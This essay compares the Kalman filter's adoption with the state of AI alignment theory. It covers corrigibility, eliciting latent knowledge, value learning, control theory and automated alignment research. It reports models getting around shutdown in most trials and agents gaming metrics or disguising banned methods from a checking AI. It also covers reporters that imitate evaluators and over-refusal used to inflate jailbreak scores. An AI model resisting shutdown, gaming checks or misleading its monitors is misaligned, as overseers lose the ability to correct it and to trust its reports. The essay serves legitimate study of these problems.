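The Kalman filter is well known because it succeeded quickly. Nobody has listed the theories that suited an existing problem equally well but were never adopted, so we can't infer from this case how often such conditions lead to rapid use. It is also tempting to treat every feature of the success as a cause.

Patents provide a rough baseline for the speed of uptake. In a 2017 study in *Science*, Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones linked 4.8 million US patents to 32 million research articles through their citations. When a patent cited an article directly, the average delay between the two was about seven years. Most of the linked patents and articles were two to four citation steps apart.

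The Ames group finished its report 20 months after Kalman's paper, about a quarter of that average. If we count to Apollo 8 instead, the delay is eight years and nine months, slightly longer than the average. The report is probably the fairer comparison, because a patent shows that somebody has worked out an application, not that anyone relies on it. Patent citations are an imperfect record, however, because they mainly serve to mark the legal limits of an invention, and they miss applications that nobody patents.

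The uptake looks fast when counted from Kalman's paper, but counting from Swerling's memorandum adds two years, and counting from Thiele's article adds eighty. Engineers adopted the filter quickly once it was in a form they could use for a problem they urgently wanted to solve.

### Necessary conditions and helpful ones

The Apollo deadline and budget helped but weren't necessary for fast uptake, because the Ames group did most of its work before it had them. The same is true of close familiarity with the mathematics, since Schmidt struggled with Kalman's paper. Some contact between the people with the theory and the people with the problem was surely needed, but several groups could have made that contact, and none of them needed a member who had mastered both subjects.

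There is better evidence that three conditions are necessary. First, somebody must need to solve a problem and be able to specify it, with a good enough model and a criterion that people can check. Thiele's method seems to have met no such need, and optimal control in chemical plants lacked much of the specification. Second, the available computers must be able to do the calculation, which ruled out the general form of Stratonovich's theory. Third, engineers need a believable test before they rely on the method. Without one, the filter might have been used in a simulation, but NASA would have had no good reason to put it aboard a crewed spacecraft.

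These judgments rest on about half a dozen cases that differ in many ways. The evidence is strongest for the computing requirement, since the arithmetic is hard to dispute. It is weakest for testing, because none of the cases is a well-specified, computable theory that failed only because nobody could test it.

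## How clearly alignment's problems are specified

The Ames engineers supplied all six parts of a specification for their lunar flight, from the state to a test before use. Alignment theorists have tried to specify several of their problems. Others think this is premature because nobody yet has the concepts to pose those problems properly.

### Rockets before Newton

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made this case in a fictional dialogue, *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018). The characters live in a world with powerful rockets but no calculus and no theory of gravity. One expects engineers to point a rocket at the Moon and steer as they go. The other, a mathematician, answers that nobody knows where to point even a perfect rocket. She is working on a simpler question, how to fire a cannonball so that it circles an airless Earth forever.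 Nobody plans to build the cannon, but people who can't answer the question don't understand orbits.

Nate Soares, then MIRI's director, argued for deconfusion in the same year. One of his examples was infinity. If 8 plus infinity equals infinity, then subtracting infinity from both sides seems to give 8 = 0. Someone who reasons this way needs a better concept of infinity, not more data or a faster computer.

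MIRI's researchers have also proposed a test for confusion about a problem, which is to ask whether anyone could write a program that solves it on an infinitely fast computer. Someone could write one for chess, because the program could follow every possible line of play to the end. They think nobody could write a program that reliably does what its users intend, even for such a computer.

If they are right, alignment is where space navigation was before Isaac Newton, not where it was in 1959. We could then learn little from Kalman's case about how soon theory could help, because the engineers who used his filter already had the law of gravity. But we may be less confused about some alignment problems than others, so each should be considered separately.

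### Corrigibility and the shutdown button

An AI system with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't pursue the goal once it's off. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) called a system *corrigible* if it cooperates with its makers' attempts to correct it, even when it has a reason to resist. They studied a simple case in which the system takes an action, its programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the system then takes a second action.

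The system chooses its actions by a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number, and it tries to make the expected number as high as possible. The programmers start with two such functions. U_N describes the system's normal task, possibly with mistakes, and U_S rewards shutting down. The problem is to combine them into one function, U, that meets five requirements:

1. The system shuts down if somebody presses the button.
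2. It has no reason to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. It has no reason to press the button itself or get somebody else to.
4. It builds other systems, or successors to itself, only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal task.

The obvious way to combine the functions is to use U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. Suppose finishing the task has a utility of 10, shutting down has a utility of 2, and the programmers press the button half the time. Leaving the button alone gives the system an expected utility of (10 + 2)/2 = 6. If disabling the button reduces utility by 1, disabling it gives 9, so the system does that. Raising the utility of a shutdown to 30 creates the opposite problem, because the system then does best by provoking its programmers into pressing the button.

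*Utility indifference* is a way to balance the two cases. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a person who guards an AI with a finger on a detonator. The AI has a reason to seize the detonator unless it is somehow indifferent to the explosion. In the version that Soares and colleagues analysed, the combined function is

U = U_N, if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f(a), if somebody does

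f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed, a] − E[U_S | pressed, a]

Here *a* is the system's first action and E is the expected value. The correction f depends only on the first action, so it doesn't change what the system does after somebody presses the button, which is to shut down. But f makes a shutdown worth exactly as much to the system as carrying on. In the example, f is 10 − 2 = 8, so both cases are worth 10. Disabling the button would be worth only 9, so the system doesn't disable it.

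The same correction makes the system fail the fourth requirement. Soares and colleagues imagined that the system writes software for the heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose that making the software obey shutdown commands takes slightly more work, lowering the value of the task from 10 to 9.9. U_S imposes a penalty of 1,000 if the machinery keeps running after a shutdown.

| Software | U_N if not pressed | U_S if pressed | Correction f | Total if pressed |
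|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys shutdown commands | 9.9 | 2 | 7.9 | 9.9 |
| Ignores them | 10 | −1,000 | 1,010 | 10 |

The system chooses the software that ignores shutdown commands, because the correction cancels the whole penalty, however large. Soares and colleagues proved that a system with this utility function will not give up even a little utility to make sure that the things it builds can be stopped.

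They also found a subtler fault, which is that the formula can give a system a reason to have the button pressed. Suppose the task is worth 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. A system that only watches the coin expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the task's expected value, given that the button is unpressed, is 10. The formula assigns that 10 to the whole plan, so the system builds the arm, which violates the third requirement.

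Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix this second fault. The first looked harder to fix because the fourth and fifth requirements conflict. A system that acts exactly as its normal task requires until somebody presses the button can't also devote effort to keeping the button effective. They didn't know how much effort it should devote to this, and pointed out that "at all costs" would also be wrong, since the system might then waste enormous resources on checking that it could still shut down.

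The Ames engineers had a criterion that turned every trade-off into one number, the expected squared error. Corrigibility has a list of things a good answer should do, but no agreed formula that captures the list. U_S, the utility function for shutting down, is also unfinished. It has to define safe shutdown, and a system halfway through constructing a building can't shut down safely just by cutting its own power.

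Later researchers have made progress on the list. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) showed that one simple form of utility indifference is brittle when the AI is learning human preferences. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) gave a design and proved that, under stated conditions, it meets the five requirements and a sixth. Yet *Human Control* (2023) reports that no algorithm so far meets all the original requirements, although one called causal indifference does better on the fourth. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a method that works with any goal and meets the first, second, third and fifth requirements, with an extension for the fourth. These results are hard to rank, probably because researchers formalize the same list in different ways.

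Researchers also disagree about which requirements belong on the list. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) drops the third, because it might be good for an AI that is about to cause a catastrophe to encourage its own shutdown. Arbital, an online reference work, leaves open whether a corrigible AI should help, for example by rebuilding a broken shutdown button, or stay passive.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

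*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), poses a problem about honesty. It describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan, and carries out a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. But a plan that swaps the diamond for a fake, or tampers with the camera, can produce a video that looks just as good.

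To predict that video correctly, the AI must in some sense have worked out that the camera will show something false. The problem is to train a *reporter*, an extra part that uses the AI's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

The natural approach is to train the reporter on easy cases, where people are sure of the answer, and hope that it stays honest on hard ones. But a reporter that predicts what a person would believe after watching the video, and gives that as its answer, would do just as well in training.

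If people label 1,000 easy cases without a mistake, the honest reporter and the one that imitates people both score 1,000. But if people get 20 of those cases wrong in a predictable way, perhaps because they always miss one kind of fake, the honest reporter scores 980 and the imitator still scores 1,000, so training favours the imitator.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turned this into theorems. It represents the world as a diagram of variables, with arrows from causes to effects, and defines an honest answer as the one that the AI itself considers most probable. The theorems cover training methods that don't favor one agent over another when both are equally capable on the training cases. If the evaluator is always right in training but would be wrong in some other situation, no such method can guarantee an honest agent. If the evaluator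 makes mistakes in training that the AI can learn to predict, every fully capable agent will imitate the evaluator.

The filter's designers would have recognised this as a lack of observability, since no number of answers to easy questions can show which of the two reporters gave them. An engineer in that position looks for a different kind of instrument. For an AI system, that instrument might examine the model's internal workings, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using such methods to supply feedback. Their theorem is narrower than their title, because it doesn't rule out methods that use more than behaviour or that favour honest agents in some other way.

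This specification also omits a large part of the original problem. It assumes that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables, but ARC called the mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's model the core difficulty. An AI might predict the video from quantities that correspond to nothing people have a word for, and it is unclear what would then count as an honest answer about the diamond.

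ARC stated its test unusually clearly. One researcher proposes a training method, another tries to describe a possible world in which it fails, and they accept the method only if nobody can find such a world. This test is much stricter than the Ames simulation, which showed that the filter worked on one plausible flight. ARC chose the worst case because it wanted methods that would not depend on how future AI happens to work.

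*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) acknowledges that the problem remains partly unsolved, but argues that its safety guarantees don't need a full solution.

### Agents inside the world they model

Most theories of rational choice treat an agent like a person playing a video game, who is outside the game, can in principle know all its rules, and isn't harmed if a character dies. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI pointed out in *Embedded Agency* (2018) that a real agent is part of the world it acts on. The agent is smaller than that world, so it can't hold a complete model of it. Other agents may predict what it will do, and it can damage or rewrite itself.

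MIRI had been working on such questions for years. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, by Soares and Fallenstein, had already listed realistic models of the world and decision theory among its research topics. These topics are not specified problems, but Vanessa Kosoy has tried to turn them into problems with mathematical answers.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every world a computer program could produce, gives simpler worlds more weight, and chooses the plan with the best expected result. No computer can run AIXI, and it assumes that the real world is one of these worlds, which fails when the real world contains other agents like itself. If two agents each try to predict the other by simulating it, the simulations never end.

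Navigators had a milder form of this problem, since a filter's model always leaves out some forces. They added process noise to account for them and hoped it was enough. Kosoy's approach, *infra-Bayesianism*, lets a hypothesis describe only part of the world and assumes the worst about the rest.

Suppose a gambler has two slot machines. Under one hypothesis, the first pays between 3 and 9 on average and the second between 5 and 6, but the hypothesis doesn't specify what determines the exact figures. A gambler who knew this hypothesis to be true could count on an average of at least 5 a round by playing the second machine, since the first guarantees only 3. A gambler who has to find out which hypothesis is true will earn less at first, and the total shortfall is called *regret*.

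In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) found a fast learning method for one class of such problems, in which the unknown constraints are linear. Its regret, or total shortfall, grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds. The square root of 10,000 is 100, so over 10,000 rounds the average shortfall is about 0.01 a round, multiplied by a factor that depends on the problem. They also proved that several slight generalisations are NP-hard, which means nobody knows a fast method that works in every case.

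This is a real specification, with a criterion, a limit on computing time and a proof, but its scope is very small. A slot machine offers the same choices however badly the gambler has played, while an agent in the real world can make mistakes it can't undo. Suppose that in one possible world action A is fatal and B is safe, and in another the reverse is true. No agent can safely learn by trial and error which world it is in. Kosoy and Pathak call their result a small step, and say they still don't know how agents like Alice and Bob can all learn about each other.

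The result fits the pattern of the 1960s, when engineers could use Kalman's linear theory but not Stratonovich's more general one. But Kalman's special case already covered a problem NASA urgently needed to solve.

### Learning what people value

If nobody can write down human values, an AI might still infer them from what people do, but the heated room from the theory of optimal control shows why this is difficult. Suppose an observer sees somebody adjust the heating with a gain of 3, and wants to know how much that person cares about temperature errors compared with heating effort. If the person knows that the room loses heat at the rate assumed earlier, a gain of 3 is optimal when the weight on temperature errors is 15. If the person wrongly believes that the room loses no heat, the same gain is optimal when the weight is 9. The observer therefore can't determine the person's values from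 this behaviour without knowing their beliefs.

The general problem is worse, because any behaviour is optimal for an agent whose only goal is to behave in exactly that way. According to Kosoy, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann concluded from such arguments that it is essentially impossible to infer goals from behaviour alone. Kosoy disagrees and proposes favouring goals that are much shorter to describe than the behaviour they explain, which counts against artificial goals such as "behave exactly like this". Kosoy conjectured that, in an idealised case, this approach would identify an agent's goals almost uniquely. The conjecture was false as stated, though other versions may be true.

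Kosoy also offers a criterion for success, under which an AI is aligned if it does what is best according to the user's utility function and beliefs, once those beliefs are updated with any further evidence the AI has. Many people object that humans are too inconsistent to have a utility function. Kosoy replies that a utility function can still be a useful approximation, as when astronomers speak of the Sun's centre of mass although nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the Sun.

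Armstrong (2015) noted in *Motivated Value Selection* that an AI already has some values while it is learning new ones, so it may have a reason to manipulate the learning. He reported a full solution for agents that work with probabilities over utility functions, but thought this might be too restrictive for agents in general.

Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley hopes to make use of an AI's uncertainty about what people want. If the AI wants to serve them, it has a reason to let them switch it off, because their decision is evidence of what they want. *Corrigibility Transformation* objects that this works only if the AI is already trying to serve people's goals, and getting it to do so is an unsolved problem. MIRI's researchers have a further objection, which *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips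 in humanity's favourite colour. The AI is uncertain about the colour but not about the paperclips, so its uncertainty doesn't protect anybody.

### Comparing the four specifications

The table shows how much of each specification exists.

| Part | Corrigibility | Eliciting latent knowledge | Embedded agency | Learning human values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | Defined in a toy model | Variables that people and the AI are assumed to share | Too large for the agent to represent | The person's goals and beliefs, with no agreed description |
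| Law of change | Assumed probabilities of a button press | Assumed in the diagram, unknown for real models | Deliberately left partly open | No agreed account of how goals and mistakes produce behaviour |
| Measurements | Whether somebody pressed the button | People's answers to easy questions | Results of past actions | What people do and say |
| Criterion | Five requirements but no agreed formula | The answer the AI thinks most probable | Low regret, in special cases | The user's utility function, which nobody can yet calculate |
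| Limits on means | Mostly unstated | Feedback can use only what developers observe | Fast computation, in special cases | Mostly unstated |
| Test before use | Proof in a toy model | Search for counterexamples | Proof in special cases | None agreed |

MIRI's claim that the field can't pose its problems was therefore too strong by 2026, at least for the simplest versions of them. But the formal versions tend to leave out what made the problems hard. Friedl and colleagues assume a shared set of variables, Kosoy and Pathak assume that choices have no lasting consequences, and the shutdown model depends on somebody having already defined a safe shutdown. The Ames group also simplified, by inventing an instrument and ignoring small forces, but its simplified flight was still close enough to the real one to be useful.

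### Specifications that come from testing

Engineers began using the filter without a complete specification and repaired it as failures such as divergence appeared. Many AI researchers think alignment will develop the same way, through experiments, human feedback and gradual deployment.

Shutdown experiments give some support to this view. Thorstad describes one by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 AI models a series of mathematics problems. Partway through, they told the models that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. When the researchers added an instruction to comply, the figure fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's figure fell to 2% when they said the instruction took priority over all others. Researchers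 at Google DeepMind then told three models exactly how to comply, which was to keep asking for the next problem, and the resistance disappeared.

The first version of the test left unclear whether shutdown took priority over finishing the task and what the models should do to allow shutdown. Repeated testing exposed those gaps, much as large residuals exposed missing forces. But Thorstad warns against reading too much into the results, because nothing in the task could have caused serious harm.

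Theorists have two main replies. Kosoy argues that without a theory, nobody can be confident that experimental results will carry over to larger models or new situations. Soares and colleagues worry about systems capable enough to hide their faults from the people testing them. A diverging Kalman filter underestimates its error, but it can't alter the sextant readings used to check it.

These replies show that the filter's history is an imperfect precedent. Repairs to the filter worked because engineers had independent evidence of where the spacecraft was. The replies don't show that testing is useless for present systems, whose failures people can often see and measure.

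### A proposal to use control theory itself

Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, takes the comparison with engineering literally and argues that formal control theory should be central to alignment. Perrier divides AI systems into ten layers, from computer hardware to society, and wants researchers to state what they can measure and control in each. A toy model of two of the layers, training and behaviour, uses the same mathematics as the LQG controller:

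w_next = w − u + ξ

y = cᵀw + v

The state w is the list of the model's *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. The control u is the adjustment made at each step, and ξ is the random error that comes from training on small batches of data. The measurement y is a single score for the model's behaviour, such as how toxic its answers are, with noise v. The fixed numbers in c say how each weight affects the score. The criterion is to minimise the expected sum, over all the steps, of

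(y − y*)² + wᵀQw + uᵀRu

where y* is the target score, and Q and R are weights in the other sense, chosen by the designer. A Kalman filter estimates w from the scores, and a linear-quadratic regulator uses the estimate to choose u.

The toy model specifies most of the problem, but it treats the wrong thing as unknown. Apollo's navigators knew how a spacecraft's position determined the angles they would measure, and had to estimate the position. AI developers can read a model's weights exactly, but they don't know how the weights determine behaviour, which the toy model takes as given in c.

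Even if the weights were hidden, we could learn very little about them from the scores. In these equations the weights change only through known adjustments and noise, so every score measures the same combination of weights, cᵀw. For a model with a billion weights, the Kalman filter would also need a covariance matrix with about 500,000 trillion distinct numbers.

The criterion is another weak point. A model can have a low toxicity score and still do things its users would hate, and a developer who trains hard on any score may get a model that exploits the score's flaws. Perrier concedes this but answers that robust control and game theory can allow for it, which they can if somebody specifies how wrong the score might be. Doyle's warning about small errors in an LQG controller's model also applies here.

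Perrier presents the equations only as an illustration and argues that approximate models can still give useful bounds on risk. That may be true for narrow properties that developers can measure well. The proposal's more general advice, to name the state, the measurement and the control before claiming that a method works, doesn't depend on the linear equations.

### Where the comparison with spaceflight is weakest

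An AI system may behave differently when people measure it, unlike a spacecraft, whose course doesn't change when someone takes a sextant sighting. The system may do so because it has a reason to mislead them or because training has rewarded it for satisfying whoever measures it. The second possibility requires no intention to deceive, as the imitating reporter shows.

Estimation theory has also dealt with objects that try to evade prediction. Wiener began with enemy aircraft, whose pilots had good reason to fly unpredictably, and treated their paths as random signals. Kosoy's methods go further and assume the worst case for whatever a hypothesis leaves open. Such assumptions can protect against an uncooperative system, but a designer who allows for every kind of deception may have no measurement left to trust. The alternative is to build systems that have no reason to deceive, as Soares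 and colleagues tried to do with the shutdown button.

The second weakness is that Apollo's engineers knew the laws of motion and gravity, which let NASA simulate a journey that nobody had made. AI developers have no comparable laws, but unlike Apollo's engineers, they can copy a system exactly, run it thousands of times and inspect every number inside it. Chemical engineers also lacked simple laws for their plants, and eventually made model predictive control work with models built from data. But they usually ran a plant near conditions they had already seen, whereas the most worrying AI failures would happen in new conditions, with systems more capable than any that people had tested.

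Finally, people disagree about what an AI should do, and no measurement can settle the disagreement, whereas everyone at NASA agreed on where the Moon was and that the crew should go there and come back. The disagreement matters less for questions of fact, such as whether the diamond is still in the vault. People with different values can want the same honest answer to that, just as engineers with different priorities could use the same filter. It matters more for value learning, which resembles the regulator in that the best settings depend on what the designer wants.

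One response is to give the AI a less ambitious goal. Christiano and colleagues suggest that an AI needn't know what people will eventually want. It could keep them safe, preserve their ability to influence the future, and leave the larger decisions to them. Corrigibility is appealing for a similar reason, since people who can correct a system don't have to get its goal right the first time. But someone still has to decide what counts as safe and whose corrections the system should accept. Kosoy avoids the second question by designing for a single user, and leaves the extension to groups "as an exercise to the reader".

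## What happens when an alignment problem has a measurable target

Nobody has an agreed formula for corrigibility, but some alignment failures are easy to count. One is *sycophancy*, a chatbot's tendency to agree with whatever its user believes. A tester can pose as a user with false beliefs in a few hundred questions and count how often the chatbot agrees. Researchers have built such tests, called *benchmarks*, for sycophancy, deception and many other failures. By 2026, AI agents could use the scores to find remedies largely by themselves.

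### Ten failures with a score

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 try to mitigate ten failures, including sycophancy, deception and giving in to *jailbreaks*, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. For each failure, Chen and colleagues picked a small open model, with 2 to 7 billion weights, that had plenty of room to improve.

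Five agents worked on each failure in parallel. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, chose a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. Another AI checked the code against the rules, which banned benchmark data and answers copied from a stronger model. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one processor, received its scores, and posted them for the other agents to build on. The agents kept working this way for up to 48 hours.

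The score on one benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the training closed:

closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A rise from 0.6 to 0.9 closes 75% of the gap. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the *geometric mean* of the shares closed, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. They therefore had to improve on every benchmark, because a method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on the third has an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of 0.

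Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also helped on another benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also used Petri, a tool in which one AI invents situations to provoke bad behaviour and grades the response. In these tests, the trained models did better than the originals on almost every failure.

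For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety research proposed 30 methods, covering seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, while the human ideas averaged 20%. The best human idea for deception came much closer to the agents' result, and Anthropic puts the agents' lead over it at 20%.

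This comparison favours the agents because they could revise a method after seeing its score and the people could not. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck in the scoring probably raised it. Chen and colleagues accept both points and don't treat the comparison as a direct contest. They also ran a fairer test of whether human guidance helps, with 30 runs that started from a human idea and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well.

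Another experiment came closer to real use. Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model than Opus 4.8, spent about 60 hours making training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not received most of its alignment training. The resulting model closed 65% of the gap on Petri, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But this time Petri was the target as well as the test, and it covered only the ten failures.

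The study's check for side effects was loose, since a model could lose about 11 points on a test of following instructions and still pass. All ten winning methods lowered that score, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvements would last if the models were then trained at length on other tasks.

### Judging proposals without a score

In that study, people had already chosen the failures and the benchmarks. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked whether models could help with the earlier step of deciding which safety research is worth doing.

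Ten safety researchers scored 135 proposals from 1 to 5. An AI had written the proposals from questions suggested by human proposals. Four researchers read each one, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. A model reads both proposals in a pair and tries to pick the better one.

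The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choice 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Guessing on 92 pairs would give a score between 40% and 60% about 19 times in 20, so Fable 5 did only marginally better than guessing could explain. The other models did no better than chance. Two of those, Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

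Baig and colleagues report that the experts' own agreement was also weak, with one researcher's preference matching another's only 53% of the time before they talked. The 77% figure applies only to the clear cases that survived the filtering. It is also a rough estimate, because for many pairs no second researcher had scored both proposals, so Baig and colleagues had to compare scores from two different people. On the 50 pairs that allowed a direct check, agreement was 83%.

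A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that the models couldn't search the web. Some of the models' errors came from favouring whichever proposal better answered the question it was written for, although the instructions told them not to concentrate on that. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 69% of the time.

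### How much the contrast proves

The two studies don't establish that AI is good at alignment research only when somebody has specified the problem, because they differ in too many other ways. Chen's agents could run an experiment and try again, while the models in TASTE made one judgment and learned nothing from it. TASTE also measures agreement with people, who may be wrong about which research will turn out to matter.

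*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave a model a fixed research problem with a score and had it design a series of experiments, which a separate coding agent carried out. The best human expert used an estimated 2.3 times as much computing time as Claude Opus 5.5 needed to reach the same level, though the ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.37. So a model can show good research judgment when it sees the results of its experiments.

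Two studies of research outside AI safety reached nearly opposite conclusions about what AI models do well. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI proposals in four fields with what researchers there went on to publish. The models matched the researchers on broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. However, a proposal can be good even if nobody publishes anything like it.

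Chen's agents did not have a full specification either, at least by the standard of the Ames group. The benchmarks gave them measurements, a criterion and a test, and the rules limited their means. But nobody could give them a law for predicting how a change in training would change a model's behaviour. They managed without one by trying about 150 methods per failure. The filter's designers needed the law of gravity because a crew on the way to the Moon can't try one course after another.

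A score can therefore make up for some of the missing theory when researchers can run many trials and mistakes do no harm. Chen and colleagues doubt that this will always work. Some failures may appear only after an AI has worked for days, which would allow far fewer trials. Others may be too rare or too new to have a benchmark.

### Properties that programmers can state exactly

A benchmark covers only the cases that somebody thought to test. *Formal verification* proves mathematically that a program has a stated property for every input in a stated range. These proofs have taken a great deal of work. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years and ran to 200,000 lines for a program of 8,700 lines, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025).

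Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected AI to change this, because an AI's mistakes in a proof do little damage: a small program called a proof checker rejects any invalid proof, and the AI has to try again. Kleppmann would rather have AI-written code with a proof that passes the checker than handwritten code.

But a proof covers only the stated property. For example, a proof that a program can't crash with a memory error on inputs up to a certain size doesn't show what happens with larger inputs, or whether the program gives the right answers.

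A specification can also state the wrong property. Suppose a programmer wants to prove that a program sorts lists, but specifies only that the output must be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and a proof checker will accept a proof that it does. The programmer can fix the specification by adding that the output must contain the same items as the input.

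That repair is easy because everyone knows what sorting is. Nobody can yet write "this model doesn't deceive its users" as a statement about a model's weights that a proof checker could test. For now, proofs can secure a model's own behaviour much less well than they can secure the software around it, such as the programs that limit which files it may open.

### Writing the problems down for outsiders

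Kalman had not been working on lunar navigation, so Schmidt had to notice that Kalman's theory applied to it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is trying to make such matches depend less on luck. In 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, which funds researchers from many fields, including people who, in the words of its call for applications, "may have never considered this topic before".

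UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* sets out the problems as questions for particular disciplines, ordered roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical, and advises readers to go straight to their own discipline. All of the questions serve two aims: preventing AI systems from taking dangerous actions even when they attempt them, and designing systems that don't attempt them. UK AISI acknowledges that some areas have much less detail, largely because its staff and collaborators have worked on them less.

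Outsiders responded in large numbers. *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (Griffin, 2026) reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, with winners in fields including mathematics, economics and cognitive science. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the first round gave over £27 million to more than 60 projects, an average of roughly £450,000. The page lists no research results. Griffin reported the awards only in March 2026, so it is too early to say whether the problem statements work. UK AISI doesn't expect to run a similar programme in 2026.

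The project supports two kinds of target, proofs and scores. Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist who advises UK AISI on the project, argues that provable guarantees suit solutions that must be "robust to optimization pressure", meaning able to withstand a system searching hard for any weakness. For scores, UK AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* asks researchers to turn conceptual problems into measurable tasks.

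Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, worked on a problem that researchers had already given a measurable target. The worry is that people will have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In the measurable version, a weak AI model supervises the training of a stronger one, and the score measures how much of the strong model's ability the training brings out. A score of 1 means that the strong model does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* reports that AI agents reached 0.97 after 800 hours of work, at a cost of about $18,000. But a weak model's mistakes may differ from a person's, so a method that works when a weak model supervises may not work when a person does.

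### When the score improves and the behaviour doesn't

The same doubt applies to every measure of this kind, because a method can raise a benchmark score without improving the property people care about. Chen and colleagues produced a clear example in their own study.

One team of agents worked to reduce *prompt injection*, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in a document it is reading. The team had one benchmark to improve instead of several, and its winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks for the same failure, the method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened it by 11.9% on the other. Anyone who saw only the first score would have thought the problem was mostly solved.

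Teams that worked on jailbreaks with a single benchmark had similar results, and some of their methods scored well by making the model refuse more requests of every kind. On one benchmark, the methods that Chen and colleagues rejected for excessive refusal closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for the methods they accepted. In the worst case, the model's score for complying with harmless requests fell to 0.06, below the allowed minimum of 0.58.

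An obvious remedy is to use several benchmarks. The geometric mean of the three prompt-injection results would have been zero. In the main study, the agents had to improve several benchmarks together, and the gains did carry over to new tests. But the gains may carry over only up to a point. Chen and colleagues ran Petri, which grades behaviour from 1 to 10 (lower is safer), on methods from different places in the benchmark rankings.

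| Method's place in the benchmark ranking | Petri grade, deception | Petri grade, prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| A tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| About the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all of the improvement came in the lower half of the ranking. There may have been nothing more to learn from the benchmarks, or such small models may be unable to behave much better. The gains may also continue, but too slowly to detect with four methods per failure.

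An agent can also exploit a score knowingly. Of the 1,601 methods in the study, Chen and colleagues caught 39 that involved cheating. Most of the agents responsible had resubmitted the same model hoping for a lucky score, but a few had tried to disguise a banned method from the AI that checked the code. None of the 39 became a reported result. Such monitoring may not always be enough. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes a run at the organisation Arcadia Impact in which a researcher who knew the task well missed that an AI worker had spent some of its time gaming the metric. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. Petri also uses an AI grader, so the same problem could affect its scores.

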